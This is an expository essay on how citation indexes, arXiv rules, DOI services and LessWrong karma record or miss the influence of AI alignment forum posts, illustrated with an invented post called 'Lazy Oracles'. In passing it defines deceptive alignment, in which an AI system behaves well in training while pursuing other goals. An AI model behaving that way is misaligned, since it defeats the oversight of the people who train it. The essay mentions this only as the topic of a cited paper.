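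Walden changes almost nothing for a post that exists only on a forum. OpenAlex did get better at reading reference lists. Haupka found 15% more references for articles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a major publisher in computing, and 16.5 million more for Elsevier. But OpenAlex still drops a reference to a post it has no record of, even if it now reads that reference more accurately.

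A forum could perhaps get its posts into OpenAlex by acting as a repository. OpenAlex collects records through a standard protocol, OAI-PMH, and asks anyone who wants to add a repository to email their server's address. LessWrong could, in theory, offer records of its Alignment Forum posts in that format. Records that matched no existing work would become new works in the core, even without PDFs. This would take more work than adding meta tags for Google Scholar, and it is unknown whether OpenAlex would accept a forum as a repository.

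### One reference in three indexes

"What failure looks like", a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways that AI could lead to catastrophe. Suppose a new arXiv paper cites it with his name, the title, the year and the Alignment Forum address. The reference is complete, and a human reader could find the post in seconds. How each of the three indexes would handle the reference is inferred below from published rules, because it is unconfirmed which of them has a record of the post.

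Google Scholar would first look for an existing record of the post. It may well have one, since Alignment Forum posts have appeared there and other papers have probably cited this one. If so, it would add one to the post's citation count. Otherwise it would create a citation-only record with Christiano's name, the title and a count of one.

Semantic Scholar would get the paper from arXiv, extract the cited post's title, author and probably year from the PDF, and look for a paper with a similar title and author. It would most likely find no record and add no citation, because the post has no PDF and doesn't look like an academic paper. The reference could still survive as text in the citing paper's marked-up bibliography. There is a small chance of a false match, because a paper on engineering or business might also be titled "What failure looks like", but the author's name should usually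 prevent it.

OpenAlex would also have the arXiv paper and could read its references from the PDF. The reference to the post has no DOI, so the software would compare the reference's other details with the works in the database. If it found no match, it would drop the reference, and the citing paper's list in OpenAlex would be one entry shorter than the printed one, with no indication that a reference was missing.

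Suppose that 40 papers cite the post in the same way. Google Scholar could show up to 40 citations, in one record or spread over several, while Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex would have no page for the post. For an ordinary paper, a researcher might reasonably trust two indexes that agree over a third that differs, but in this case the two that agree would both be wrong.

Anyone can test these inferences by searching each index for the post's title, including OpenAlex's expansion corpus. A more informative test is to take a paper known to cite the post and compare its printed reference list with the list in each index. If the post has a record but is missing from an index's list, the software failed to extract or match the reference. If most of the paper's other references are missing too, the problem is with the citing paper, not the post.

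The indexes may also differ in whether they can recover a lost citation. If Christiano put a paper version on arXiv tomorrow, all three would probably have a record of it before long. Semantic Scholar keeps the bibliographies of open-access papers, so it could in principle link the old references to the new record. OpenAlex would have to recheck the papers' reference lists, and its explanation of how it builds citations doesn't include that step. OpenAlex's count for the post might then include only papers it processed after the record appeared, even though other researchers have cited the post since 2019.

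## Posts that were given a paper version

An author can avoid most of these problems by writing a paper version of a post. In August 2022 a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum urged alignment researchers to do this and put the papers on arXiv. People who had tried it replied with how many hours they had spent, how many citations they had received and, in some cases, how they had been rejected.

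### The 2022 proposal and the replies

The proposal's main argument for paper versions was visibility. A paper on arXiv turns up in Google Scholar, reaches readers through newsletters, and collects visible citations, which attract more readers, some of whom cite it in turn. Two other arguments were that machine learning researchers look more credible citing an arXiv paper than a forum post, and that a paper probably makes it harder for somebody else to claim the idea.

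The proposal recommended arXiv for substantial work, not for most LessWrong posts. Its examples were Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines and Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles", neither of which was on arXiv at the time. It estimated that submitting a post that only needed converting to a PDF would take less than an hour if everything went well.

A former research consultant, who had compiled evidence summaries for government and industry, said that anything missing from Google Scholar and the publication repositories was almost always excluded. One commenter doubted that arXiv offered much besides status, arguing that anyone who searched for an AI safety topic would find the forum posts first and that a web page is easier to read than a PDF. That may be true of a general web search, but the consultant's experience matters more for citation counts, because evidence summaries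 and papers have reference lists. Another commenter noted that some researchers avoid publicity on purpose, for fear of speeding up AI development.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, supported putting forum posts on arXiv but wanted high standards. He thought that work that took less than about 300 hours probably shouldn't go there, and said that moderators had warned some professors against submitting papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. He also recommended the standard formatting of machine learning conferences, which he thought ruled out exporting blog posts automatically. A developer had nearly finished an export feature for the two forums before shelving it, and offered to complete it if enough people were interested. It is unconfirmed whether the feature was completed.

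People's experiences with arXiv's moderators varied widely. David Holmes had 28 papers there and had never faced a delay, usually spending less than 15 minutes per submission, but he had never used the computer science section. Another commenter said decisions took weeks and came without explanation, and thought moderators especially disliked independent researchers without a PhD. David Manheim had submitted work without an affiliation and had no trouble, even with a paper he later considered poorly researched. He guessed that an alignment post with over 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum, or over 100 on LessWrong, would probably be accepted.

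### Goodhart's law as a post and as a paper

Manheim's own best example began as a post by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Garrabrant published "Goodhart Taxonomy" on LessWrong on 30 December 2017, according to the EA Forum. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it, and the post distinguished four ways this happens.

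Citation counts can illustrate all four. In the regressional case, choosing the most cited papers also selects for luck, so on average those papers will be less good than their counts suggest. In the extremal case, citations might track quality among ordinary papers but not among the few with tens of thousands of citations. In the causal case, an author adds fifty references to their own earlier work, which raises its citation count without improving it. In the adversarial case, people act on goals of their own. An example on the EA Forum is a university that promotes researchers for the number of papers they publish, so some researchers cut one paper into three.

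By March 2018 there was a paper. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant announced that Manheim had helped write up the taxonomy in more detail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, kept the four categories and added simple mathematical models. The model for the regressional case is

M = G + noise

where G is the true goal and M is the measure that stands in for it. Anything with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a lot of noise in its favour. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids this, unless the measure is exact.

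They also divided the other three categories. Extremal failures can come from a simplified model that works only within the observed range, or from a real change in how things behave beyond it. Causal failures come in three forms, depending on where in the chain of causes someone intervenes. The adversarial category now included two kinds of "cobra effect", named after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Manheim later said he had extended the work partly to cover points where he disagreed with the post.

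By Manheim's count, the paper received 7 citations in its first year and 50 more by August 2022. He had pushed for a paper and thought the exposure was well worth it. Its current count in Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex is unconfirmed. A 2024 copy of a list from CitEc, a citation index for economics, gives it 5 citations. Manheim's CitEc profile, updated in May 2026, shows 21 for all his works. The CitEc counts are probably low mainly because most people who cite a paper on AI alignment aren't economists.

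Manheim had also put two other pieces of forum work on arXiv, and Google had found no citations of either by August 2022. Both are listed under 2022 in dblp, a computer science bibliography, so they were at most eight months old at the time. The Goodhart paper had also started slowly, with seven citations in its first year.

### How long a conversion takes

The best-documented conversion produced one of those two papers, about why people work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act. Issa Rice first published it as a post on the Alignment Forum. Rice guessed that writing the post took less than 20 hours, though most of the reading and thinking had happened during an earlier project. Rice then logged another 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim, who also worked on the paper, spent an estimated 20 to 60 more hours on it and was surprised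 that the total came closer to 150. By these figures, the conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post.

Manheim thought that much of this time had improved the work by adding valuable writing, figures and citations. He did not see the same value in changing to a more scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagrams in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most technical papers use.

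The Goodhart paper took a similar effort. Manheim estimated that several people spent about 100 hours in total extending, typesetting and polishing it, in addition to the work on the post and perhaps 50 hours of discussion around it.

A conversion can be much cheaper when the original is already close to a report. Manheim's third example, a summary of a series of posts on modelling AI risk, came from a project that had taken between 1,000 and 3,000 hours. Publishing it on arXiv required another couple of thousand dollars of editing, which was probably a few dozen hours' work. The team didn't use LaTeX and left the diagrams as screenshots.

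### Which version gets the citations

When a post has a paper version, later authors have to choose which one to cite, and the paper is usually easier. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses trained AI systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal of their training. It appeared on arXiv on 5 June 2019. It is also on the Alignment Forum as a series of posts, according to a copy of MIRI's web page kept by the Longterm Wiki. The arXiv page has a DOI, a reference to copy, and links to the work in Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, while anyone who cites the forum version has to write the reference by hand.

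A series of posts also makes comparison harder, because each post has its own karma while the paper has a single citation count. If a later paper cites Hubinger and colleagues only for their account of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training while pursuing other goals, the citation still counts for the whole paper. Anyone making the comparison would have to choose whether to set the paper's citations against the karma of the first post, the most popular post, or the whole series.

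Suppose Tamsin Quill turns "Lazy Oracles" into an arXiv paper. Over the next few years 45 papers cite only the arXiv version, 10 cite only the post, and 5 cite both. The arXiv version then has 50 citations and the post has 15. Adding them gives 65, which counts the 5 papers twice. The number of papers that cite the work in some form is

50 + 15 − 5 = 60

An index with no record of the post would show only the 50. Someone who studied forum posts and ignored paper versions would find at most 15, and might conclude that the idea had hardly reached academia. To get 60, a researcher needs to know that the two versions belong together and to have the lists of citing papers as well as the totals.

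An index that groups versions by title and author would probably list the post "Goodhart Taxonomy" and the paper "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" as separate works, because their titles differ and the paper has an extra author. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the post in their reference list as the earlier discussion they expand on, which gives the post one citation if the index can record it. A reader who follows that reference can credit the post for the taxonomy, but citations of the paper aren't added to the post's count.

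Even if 60 were the correct total, it would not show how much of the paper's influence should be credited to the post. A paper that mentions regressional Goodhart is using a category from Garrabrant's post, while one that mentions the non-causal cobra effect is using something that Manheim and Garrabrant added. Both count as one citation of the same paper, so telling them apart requires reading the citing sentences. Crediting the post with every citation would therefore overstate its influence, but crediting it with none would be worse here, because the paper's whole structure comes from the post.

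Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI reached arXiv more than a year after it first came out. Anyone who cited it in that first year had to cite another version, so the arXiv record could easily be missing the earliest citations.

Authors tend to convert the posts they think are best into papers, and they often improve the work along the way. Those posts would probably have had more citations anyway, so comparing them with posts that have no paper version is not a reliable way to measure the benefit of conversion.

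### Refusals, and arXiv's newer rules

arXiv refuses some conversions. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had written a long post on grokking, in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, abruptly learns the general rule. Nanda printed the post to a PDF and submitted it, and arXiv rejected it. Commenters blamed the formatting. One reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had apparently liked the content. Nanda was paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, but arXiv rejected the properly typeset version too, without giving a reason. He took this with good humour, but he counted it against the claim that arXiv was an easy option.

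Nanda, Lieberum and three co-authors developed the research into a paper that appeared on arXiv in January 2023 and at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, later that year. Citations of the paper are evidence that the research mattered, but weaker evidence that the post did, since the paper had more authors and new material.

Steven Byrnes had a similar experience with "Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety", a series of posts. He hired someone to write scripts that turned it into a PDF, but arXiv rejected it without saying why. Byrnes suspected the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the content, which crossed disciplines and had little mathematics. arXiv asks for carefully prepared sections and references and a sufficiently neutral tone, so any of these could have been enough for a rejection. He was content to put the PDF on OSF, a general research repository that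 can give it a DOI, so the series could still have a record in an index.

These refusals suggest that Manheim's rule of thumb about upvotes was too optimistic. According to its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv typically doesn't accept opinion pieces, proposals for future research or very short work, which excludes much of what alignment researchers post on forums. The rules have also become stricter. Since October 2025, review articles and position papers in computer science must have passed peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them, according to its notice *Attention Authors* (2025). The Decoder reports that the change followed a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated, and that arXiv will probably reject those submitted without proof of acceptance. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social impact of technology.

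The rule affects conceptual posts most. Christiano's "What failure looks like" has no experiments or theorems, so a moderator could easily treat a paper version as a position paper. The Goodhart paper is easier to defend as research because it offers definitions and models, but a moderator would still have to agree. An author in this position can submit to a journal before arXiv. The Alignment Journal requires a preprint, so the author might first post the paper somewhere like OSF, then send it to arXiv after the journal accepts it.

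First-time authors may also need someone to endorse them on arXiv. The 2022 proposal advised them to submit from an academic email address, which often removed that requirement. Since 21 January 2026, an academic address has not been enough, and newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field (Library Learning Space, 2026). In mathematics, *Math Endorsement* says that an account may still qualify automatically if the author has an institutional address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. Alignment researchers can probably find endorsers easily because many of their colleagues publish on arXiv, but a newcomer who writes one excellent LessWrong post may not know anyone who could endorse them.

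Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has also limited each submitter to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out how to deal with authors who use AI tools. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024. The limit hasn't reduced the total so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

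Few people would want to convert more than two posts a month. But rejected submissions count towards the limit, according to a summary by Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), so two failed attempts like Nanda's would use up a month's allowance. Papers that a co-author submits don't count. One idea from the 2022 discussion was to pay someone to convert and submit other people's posts. That person could now submit only two a month, unless the authors uploaded the finished papers themselves.

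### DOIs for blog posts

A post can get a record without becoming an arXiv paper. Many universities run repositories that accept work from their own researchers. Stanford advertises its Digital Repository to Stanford authors whose reviews and position papers arXiv now turns away, and promises them an immediate DOI. Several Max Planck institutes in Germany list their researchers' blog posts in the Max Planck Society's repository, according to *Requirements for a cooperative information infrastructure for the digital preservation of scholarly blogs* (Ochsner and Pampel, 2026). Independent researchers, who write a good deal of the alignment material on forums, usually have no such repository.

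Other services register a DOI for the blog post itself, without a paper version, and Ochsner and Pampel describe two of them. Hypotheses hosts blogs in the humanities and social sciences and automatically gives a DOI to every new post on the blogs in its catalogue. Rogue Scholar, which launched in 2023, archives blogs hosted elsewhere and registers a DOI for each post with Crossref or DataCite. It listed 171 blogs in October 2025. Both services cover the registration costs, which a blogger registering DOIs alone would have to pay.

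DOIs are still rare on blogs. Ochsner and Pampel examined 866 German scholarly blogs and found that those with DOIs were mostly on the German branch of Hypotheses. They also interviewed 13 bloggers, who wanted their posts to be citable but needed tools to handle the technical work. The sample contains few blogs in the natural sciences and engineering, partly because those fields have no comparable platform.

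Rogue Scholar would suit a researcher's personal blog better than it would suit LessWrong, because it accepts only blogs about scholarly topics and LessWrong covers much more. The blog's owner has to opt in, provide the full text through a feed that software can read, and publish under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse the text with credit. Each post also needs a title and named authors. Quill could meet all of these conditions without rewriting "Lazy Oracles" by copying it to a blog of her own under her real name.

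She would also benefit from adding a reference list, because the works that "Lazy Oracles" cites could then receive citations from it. Rogue Scholar looks for a heading labelled "References", extracts the links beneath it, and includes them in the data it sends to Crossref or DataCite. It doesn't capture references without links.

A post with a Rogue Scholar DOI should get a record in OpenAlex, though Semantic Scholar might still leave it out because it has no PDF. The DOI would help most if papers cited it instead of the LessWrong address. If Quill later wrote an arXiv version, that version would have its own DOI, which would probably split the citation count between the two.

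## Finding forum posts in the reference lists of papers

A researcher can count a post's citations by searching the text of papers for forum addresses and post titles, even if the post has no DOI, paper version or record in an index. This works because the papers' reference lists still include the references that OpenAlex drops. It takes far more work than looking up a citation count, but anyone can check the result against those lists.

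### How the LSE counted citations of its blogs

The London School of Economics (LSE) has used this method on its own blogs. Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, reports that a Scopus search in June 2017 found more than 800 journal articles or books citing LSE posts. The number had grown each year. Scopus suits this kind of search because it keeps references to works it doesn't index. The idea came from Kousha and Thelwall, who had counted citations of BBC news articles.

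The LSE team then used a program called Webometric Analyst to list the addresses of the cited posts. Sorting the list alphabetically grouped repeated addresses together, showing which posts had been cited several times. One of them, a 2011 post by Jason Priem about how academics use Twitter, had six citations.

The LSE's Impact Blog, which covers academic publishing and research impact, had more than 200 citations, the most of any LSE blog, although two of the politics blogs had about as many readers. Arrebola suggests that researchers in some fields are more willing to cite blogs than those in others. A low count may therefore reflect a field's citation habits as much as the quality of the posts.

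LSE academics cited the blogs more than researchers at any other institution did. One of them, Tim Oliver, said he cited his own posts because he had written them as "glorified footnotes" to his published work. The total of 800 appears to include self-citations like these.

The same search of Scopus would probably miss many of the preprints that cite alignment posts, so a study of forum posts needs its own collection of papers. It has five steps:

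1. Choose a body of papers.
2. Extract their reference lists.
3. Search the references for lesswrong.com, alignmentforum.org and the titles of known posts.
4. Merge different addresses for the same post.
5. Remove citations by the post's own authors.

### Choosing the papers

While building a dataset of alignment writing for *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found that a poor selection of papers can produce a trend that doesn't exist. They collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 707 alignment papers from arXiv, and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, as well as books, interview transcripts, wiki entries and newsletter summaries. For comparison, they added about 28,000 LessWrong posts.

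They downloaded the forum posts through GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forums, and left out event announcements. For arXiv papers, they started with a bibliography from 2020. They added papers from two other bibliographies and a newsletter, and some they had found themselves, then removed any that weren't about alignment.

In this collection, the number of alignment papers on arXiv fell sharply after 2019, while the number of Alignment Forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected they had missed recent papers. To find them, they used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers representing its content. They trained a classifier on these lists to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that the 707 cited. Given one paper of each kind, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher about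 three times in four, compared with half the time by chance.

They ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's main AI category and kept those that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, and the fall disappeared. Alignment papers on arXiv now seemed to be increasing as fast as Alignment Forum posts. The original fall almost certainly came from relying on an old bibliography, but the size of the rise is less certain. The added papers outnumber the original ones by more than six to one, and an imperfect classifier will let in some ordinary AI papers, probably more each year as the category grows.

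Neither version of the collection is well suited to a search for forum citations. The set of 707 papers has too few from after 2019, when there were many more Alignment Forum posts to cite. The larger set probably includes many papers whose authors had no reason to cite a forum, which would make forum citations look rarer than they are in alignment research.

Kirchner and colleagues followed the papers' references only to other arXiv papers, and they don't report how many of the papers cite forum posts. Their evidence about links between the forum and arXiv comes from the similarity of the texts. They sorted posts and papers into five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. Theoretical and governance work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv, with a gradual transition between the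 two. Researchers could write about similar subjects without citing each other, so the clusters can't replace a citation count. They do suggest that a sample of arXiv papers will lean towards applied topics, on which the forum has fewer posts to cite.

The team put the dataset and the code for collecting it on GitHub in 2022 and planned to publish regular updates to the analysis. It is unconfirmed whether they did or whether anyone has maintained the dataset since. The dataset contains both posts and full-length papers, so it could still be a starting point for a search of work up to mid-2022, if the conversion to plain text kept the papers' bibliographies.

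### Finding the references

Extracting text from a PDF often damages web addresses. Kirchner and colleagues' reference list includes the addresses of five posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Extraction can put spaces around the full stops and slashes, so that "lesswrong.com" becomes "lesswrong . com", and a simple search then finds none of the five. The clickable links in the same PDF are intact, but a link that runs over several printed lines can be stored several times, so a program that counted links would count each post more than once.

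The address of a forum post contains a 17-character code followed by words from the post's title. In at least four of the references in *AI Alignment*, the long survey of the field, a space splits this code in two. You can still find these entries by searching for the forum's name, but not by searching for the code.

One of the four is Christiano's "What failure looks like". Kirchner and colleagues cite the same post, but give only its author, title, year and the words "Alignment Forum". A search for the post's code would therefore miss both citations, a search for forum addresses would find one, and a search for the title would find both.

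Titles cause other errors. The survey lists four posts by the end of their web address instead of their title, with the hyphens left in, as in "continuing-the-takeoffs-debate". It lists Richard Ngo's post on definitions and examples of gradient hacking as "Gradient hacking", which is also the title of the 2019 post that coined the term, so a title search could easily credit the wrong post.

Even papers can appear under unexpected titles. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists the study by Kirchner and colleagues as *Researching Alignment Research*. The reference includes the study's arXiv number, so a careful search can still identify it. A reference that gives the wrong title for a forum post and omits its address has no such identifier. The safest approach is to search for both addresses and titles, ignore spaces and hyphens, and have a person check every match.

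### Merging addresses and removing self-citations

The LessWrong and Alignment Forum copies of a post are easy to merge, because both addresses contain the same code. A copy on a personal blog has an unrelated address, so a researcher has to match it by title and author.

What counts as one work can also be unclear. Two of the forum addresses in *AI Alignment* lead to a whole series of posts. The survey also cites "Deceptive alignment" and "The inner alignment problem", two posts from the series by Hubinger and colleagues, alongside the paper version of the series. A study of individual documents would count three references here, while a study of the work as a whole would count one citing paper. A researcher should choose one of these rules before counting and apply it throughout.

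Removing self-citations requires the names of the posts' authors, which are often wrong in reference lists. The survey lists one author as "Michaelcohen", a username. Another entry lists two usernames and the language models GPT-4 and Claude as its four authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives "Alignment Forum" as the author of a post. If Tamsin Quill cited her post "Lazy Oracles" in a paper and listed its author as tamsin_q, a program that compared names would probably miss the self-citation.

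Self-citations show that a post contributed to later research, but they are weak evidence that it influenced anyone else. A study comparing citations with karma should therefore exclude them or report them separately.

### Three reference lists counted by hand

Counting by hand avoids most of the software errors, but the sample is very small. The counts below cover the February 2024 version of *AI Alignment*, Kirchner and colleagues' paper, and Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026). They include only references that give an address for a post or series on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

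| Paper | References counted | With a forum address | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | 54 | 5 | 9.3% |
| *AI Alignment* | first 634 | 29 | 4.6% |
| Großmann | 94 | 0 | 0% |

Of the survey's 29 addresses, 25 are on the Alignment Forum and 4 are on LessWrong. The count covers the alphabetical reference list only up to Schuett, so the shares for the whole list could be slightly different.

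The count for Kirchner and colleagues leaves out two EA Forum posts and a link to the Alignment Forum's home page. It also misses three Alignment Forum posts that they cite without a web address. Including those three would raise the total to 8 of 54, or 14.8%. Searching this list for addresses would miss three of the eight posts even if the software made no mistakes.

Großmann cites no forum posts but does cite six web pages from AI companies and research organizations, so the paper doesn't exclude informal sources. For some ideas from the forums, it cites papers instead. For Goodhart's law, it cites the arXiv paper by Manheim and Garrabrant, which grew out of Garrabrant's LessWrong post. For deceptive alignment, it cites a 2024 paper by Ngo and two co-authors, not the earlier account by Hubinger and colleagues. A search for forum addresses would find neither connection. Someone could find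 the first by also searching for paper versions of forum posts, but could find the second only by reading Großmann's paper and knowing the history of the idea.

The three lists contain 34 forum addresses in 782 references, or 4.3%, but about four-fifths of the references come from the survey. The sample can't show what is typical of alignment papers, because the three weren't chosen at random. Kirchner and colleagues were studying the Alignment Forum itself, so they had unusual reason to cite it. One paper can't represent its year, so the lack of forum addresses in the newest paper isn't evidence of a decline.

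The three lists show that the share varies widely between papers, and that some papers cite enough posts to justify a larger search. A random sample of about 100 alignment papers would be enough to estimate, to within roughly ten percentage points, the proportion that cite at least one post. Measuring the influence of individual posts would take many more papers, because most posts would have no citations in a sample of that size.

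### Missing and dead addresses

References without addresses are common in other fields too. Kamei, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Grey Literature in Software Engineering*, examined how literature reviews published between 2011 and 2018 used grey literature, meaning material that hadn't gone through peer review. They checked 1,246 references from 126 reviews:

- 309 (24.8%) gave no web address.
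- 295 (23.7%) gave an address that no longer worked properly.
- 642 (51.5%) gave an address that still worked.

If references to forum posts lacked web addresses at the same rate, a search for addresses would find only about 75 of every 100 references. The real rate could be quite different, because most of the material in the study wasn't from forums. The most common types were books, technical reports and theses, which people often cite without an address. Someone citing a forum post has more reason to include one, because the post has no publisher or page numbers to help a reader find it.

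A reference that contains "lesswrong.com" still counts as a forum citation when its address is dead, but the researcher can no longer open the page to check its title and author, or to see whether it is a copy of another post. Of the 937 references that had an address, 31% had a dead one. The study's abstract gives the share as 49%, but that figure includes references that never had an address.

Some sources don't appear in the reference list. The reviews mentioned 1,314 pieces of grey literature, and Kamei and colleagues couldn't find 41 of them in the lists. Alignment papers can also link to a post in a footnote without listing it as a reference. Searching the full text would find those links, but it would also find web addresses in acknowledgements and data descriptions, such as the table where Kirchner and colleagues list the sites they collected from. A person would have to read each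 match to decide whether it was a citation.

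## Karma and links between posts

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum produce two counts, karma and pingbacks. Neither depends on a citation index, so they cover posts that Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex have all missed. Working out what the counts measure is harder than obtaining them.

### How votes become a score

A reader can give a post a normal upvote or downvote with one click, or a strong one by holding the button down. The vote's weight depends on the reader's karma, which is the sum of the karma on everything they have posted. *Vote Strength*, by LessWrong developer jimrandomh, lists the values as of April 2024. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a user with no karma, 3 points at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 10 at 25,000, and a maximum of 16 at 500,000. Downvotes subtract points on the same scale.

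Suppose ten people vote on "Lazy Oracles", the invented post by Tamsin Quill. Leaving out Quill's own vote, its karma could be any of these:

| The ten voters | Calculation | Karma |
|---|---|---|
| Ten new users, normal upvotes | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Ten users with 1,000 karma, normal upvotes | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| The same ten users, strong upvotes | 10 × 6 | 60 |
| Ten users with 25,000 karma, strong upvotes | 10 × 10 | 100 |
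| Seven new users, normal upvotes; three users with 25,000 karma, strong downvotes | 7 × 1 − 3 × 10 | −23 |

In the last case, the post has a negative score even though seven of the ten voters liked it. A score of 100 could come from ten veterans or a hundred newcomers. LessWrong's data also includes the number of votes on each post, which anyone studying karma should collect too.

People who use strong votes freely get more influence. A user with 100 karma who strong-votes on everything adds 3 points each time, while a veteran who casts only normal votes adds 2. When LessWrong introduced strong votes in 2018, its team hoped that good faith and the slight inconvenience of holding down a button would prevent overuse.

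Posts on the Alignment Forum have a second score. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, LessWrong shows a main score that combines karma from both sites and a smaller one for Alignment Forum karma, while the Alignment Forum shows only its own. When an Alignment Forum member votes on the LessWrong copy, both scores change. Because the forum has few full members, its scores reflect the votes of a much smaller and more expert group of voters. A researcher who took some scores from one site and some from the other would be mixing two different measures.

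Since 2022 readers have also been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment. This vote doesn't affect the comment's position on the page or its author's karma. It was meant to let people reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, a discussion on the EA Forum, reports a strong positive relationship between the two votes there. Readers may be upvoting whatever they agree with, or good comments may be right more often. LessWrong introduced the agreement vote for comments but not posts, so readers could show agreement with a post in one click only by adding to its karma.

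### What moves karma besides quality

A post's karma depends heavily on how many people see it. If 5% of readers give a 2-point upvote, 400 readers produce 40 karma and 4,000 readers produce 400. LessWrong's front page ranks recent posts with a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers. The formula balances karma against age, so a post that gets votes early stays near the top for longer and more people can vote on it. Moderators also affect how many people see a post by deciding which posts count as "frontpage" material, meaning that they are broadly relevant, not tied to recent events, and written to explain rather than persuade. The default front page hides the rest.

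Early votes may also influence later voters directly. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested this on Reddit, a large discussion site with a similar voting system. Over several months, their program picked 93,019 new posts and randomly gave each one an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later they recorded the scores, excluding their own votes. A single upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, a downvote lowered the score by 37%, while an upvote made no reliable difference.

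The votes in the Reddit experiment were worth one point each. A single early reader on LessWrong can add or remove ten points, which could have a larger effect, though LessWrong readers might pay less attention to the score than Reddit users do. Nobody seems to have run the experiment on LessWrong.

Voting may work better than the Reddit experiment suggests. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) used the timing of votes on Reddit and Hacker News to estimate how many votes each article would have received if the sites had shown every article to the same number of people, without bias. Actual popularity matched this estimate better than expected. The Hacker News result is especially relevant because LessWrong uses the same ranking formula. But Stoddard's measure of quality is appeal to the site's readers, so an article could score highly and still be wrong.

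Karma has also become easier to earn over time. In the comments on *History of LessWrong*, a collection of graphs from 2018, a member of the site's team attributed the recent rise in karma mostly to inflation, because votes had become heavier and the rules for authors' automatic votes on their own posts had changed. The EA Forum, which copied LessWrong's voting system, provides an example. One of its posts from 2014 had 70 karma from 69 votes in 2019, and later had 179 karma from 125 votes. The first 69 votes averaged a net of about one point each, and the next 56 almost two.

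*Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, an analysis of around 5,000 EA Forum posts, found that average karma per post rose steadily for years before levelling off somewhat. Heavier votes can't explain the whole rise, because readership was also growing. Whatever the cause, a post from 2012 with 60 karma may have impressed its readers more than a post from 2022 with 150, so it is safer to compare posts from the same year.

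An author's reputation probably helps too, since regular readers know whose work they like. In two Reddit communities that let users display their academic degrees, posts that showed a degree tended to get more votes, even after researchers adjusted for topic and other differences. A well-known alignment researcher on LessWrong probably gets a similar advantage and also has more readers.

Topic and style affect karma in ways that have little to do with research value. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) compared upvotes on LessWrong comments that made different kinds of argument about similar subjects. Personal and anecdotal comments got the most upvotes whatever the subject, and inductive arguments, which generalize from cases, did worse than on the Reddit forum used for comparison. Posts may differ from comments, but if readers vote on them the same way, karma will match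 citations less closely, since academic papers rarely cite anecdotes.

Effort is also a poor predictor of karma. One LessWrong writer spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which got 71 and 36 karma. Three posts that took the same writer a few hours each got 57, 60 and 121. Difficult technical posts are at a further disadvantage because few people can judge them. If only thirty readers can follow a proof and each gives it a 2-point upvote, it gets 60 karma, and a pleasant essay can get more than that in an afternoon.

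### Should some votes count for more?

LessWrong gives experienced users heavier votes so that people who have earned the community's trust have more say than newcomers. This makes it harder to swing a score with fake accounts or a crowd from another site. The team also didn't want authors to aim for the most likes, because it thought that would reward the clickbait found elsewhere on the internet. An EA Forum moderator has said that weighted votes help keep moderation there manageable, and that most posts voted below zero deserve it.

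*Revisiting the karma system*, an EA Forum post, argues against giving heavier votes to users with more karma. The most active users have the most karma, and they also tend to be the most committed to the community's existing beliefs. They already have more influence because they vote often, and heavier votes multiply it. The post's author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had a strong vote worth 5 points, close to 6, and felt this was far too much compared with a beginner's.

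The system is also circular, because votes give a user karma, karma gives their votes more weight, and those votes decide who else gains karma. One EA Forum user proposed basing a person's voting power on how many different people had upvoted them, which would weaken this loop. LessWrong already limits it by making vote weight grow much more slowly than karma. A strong vote from a user with 500,000 karma counts less than three times as much as one from a user with 1,000.

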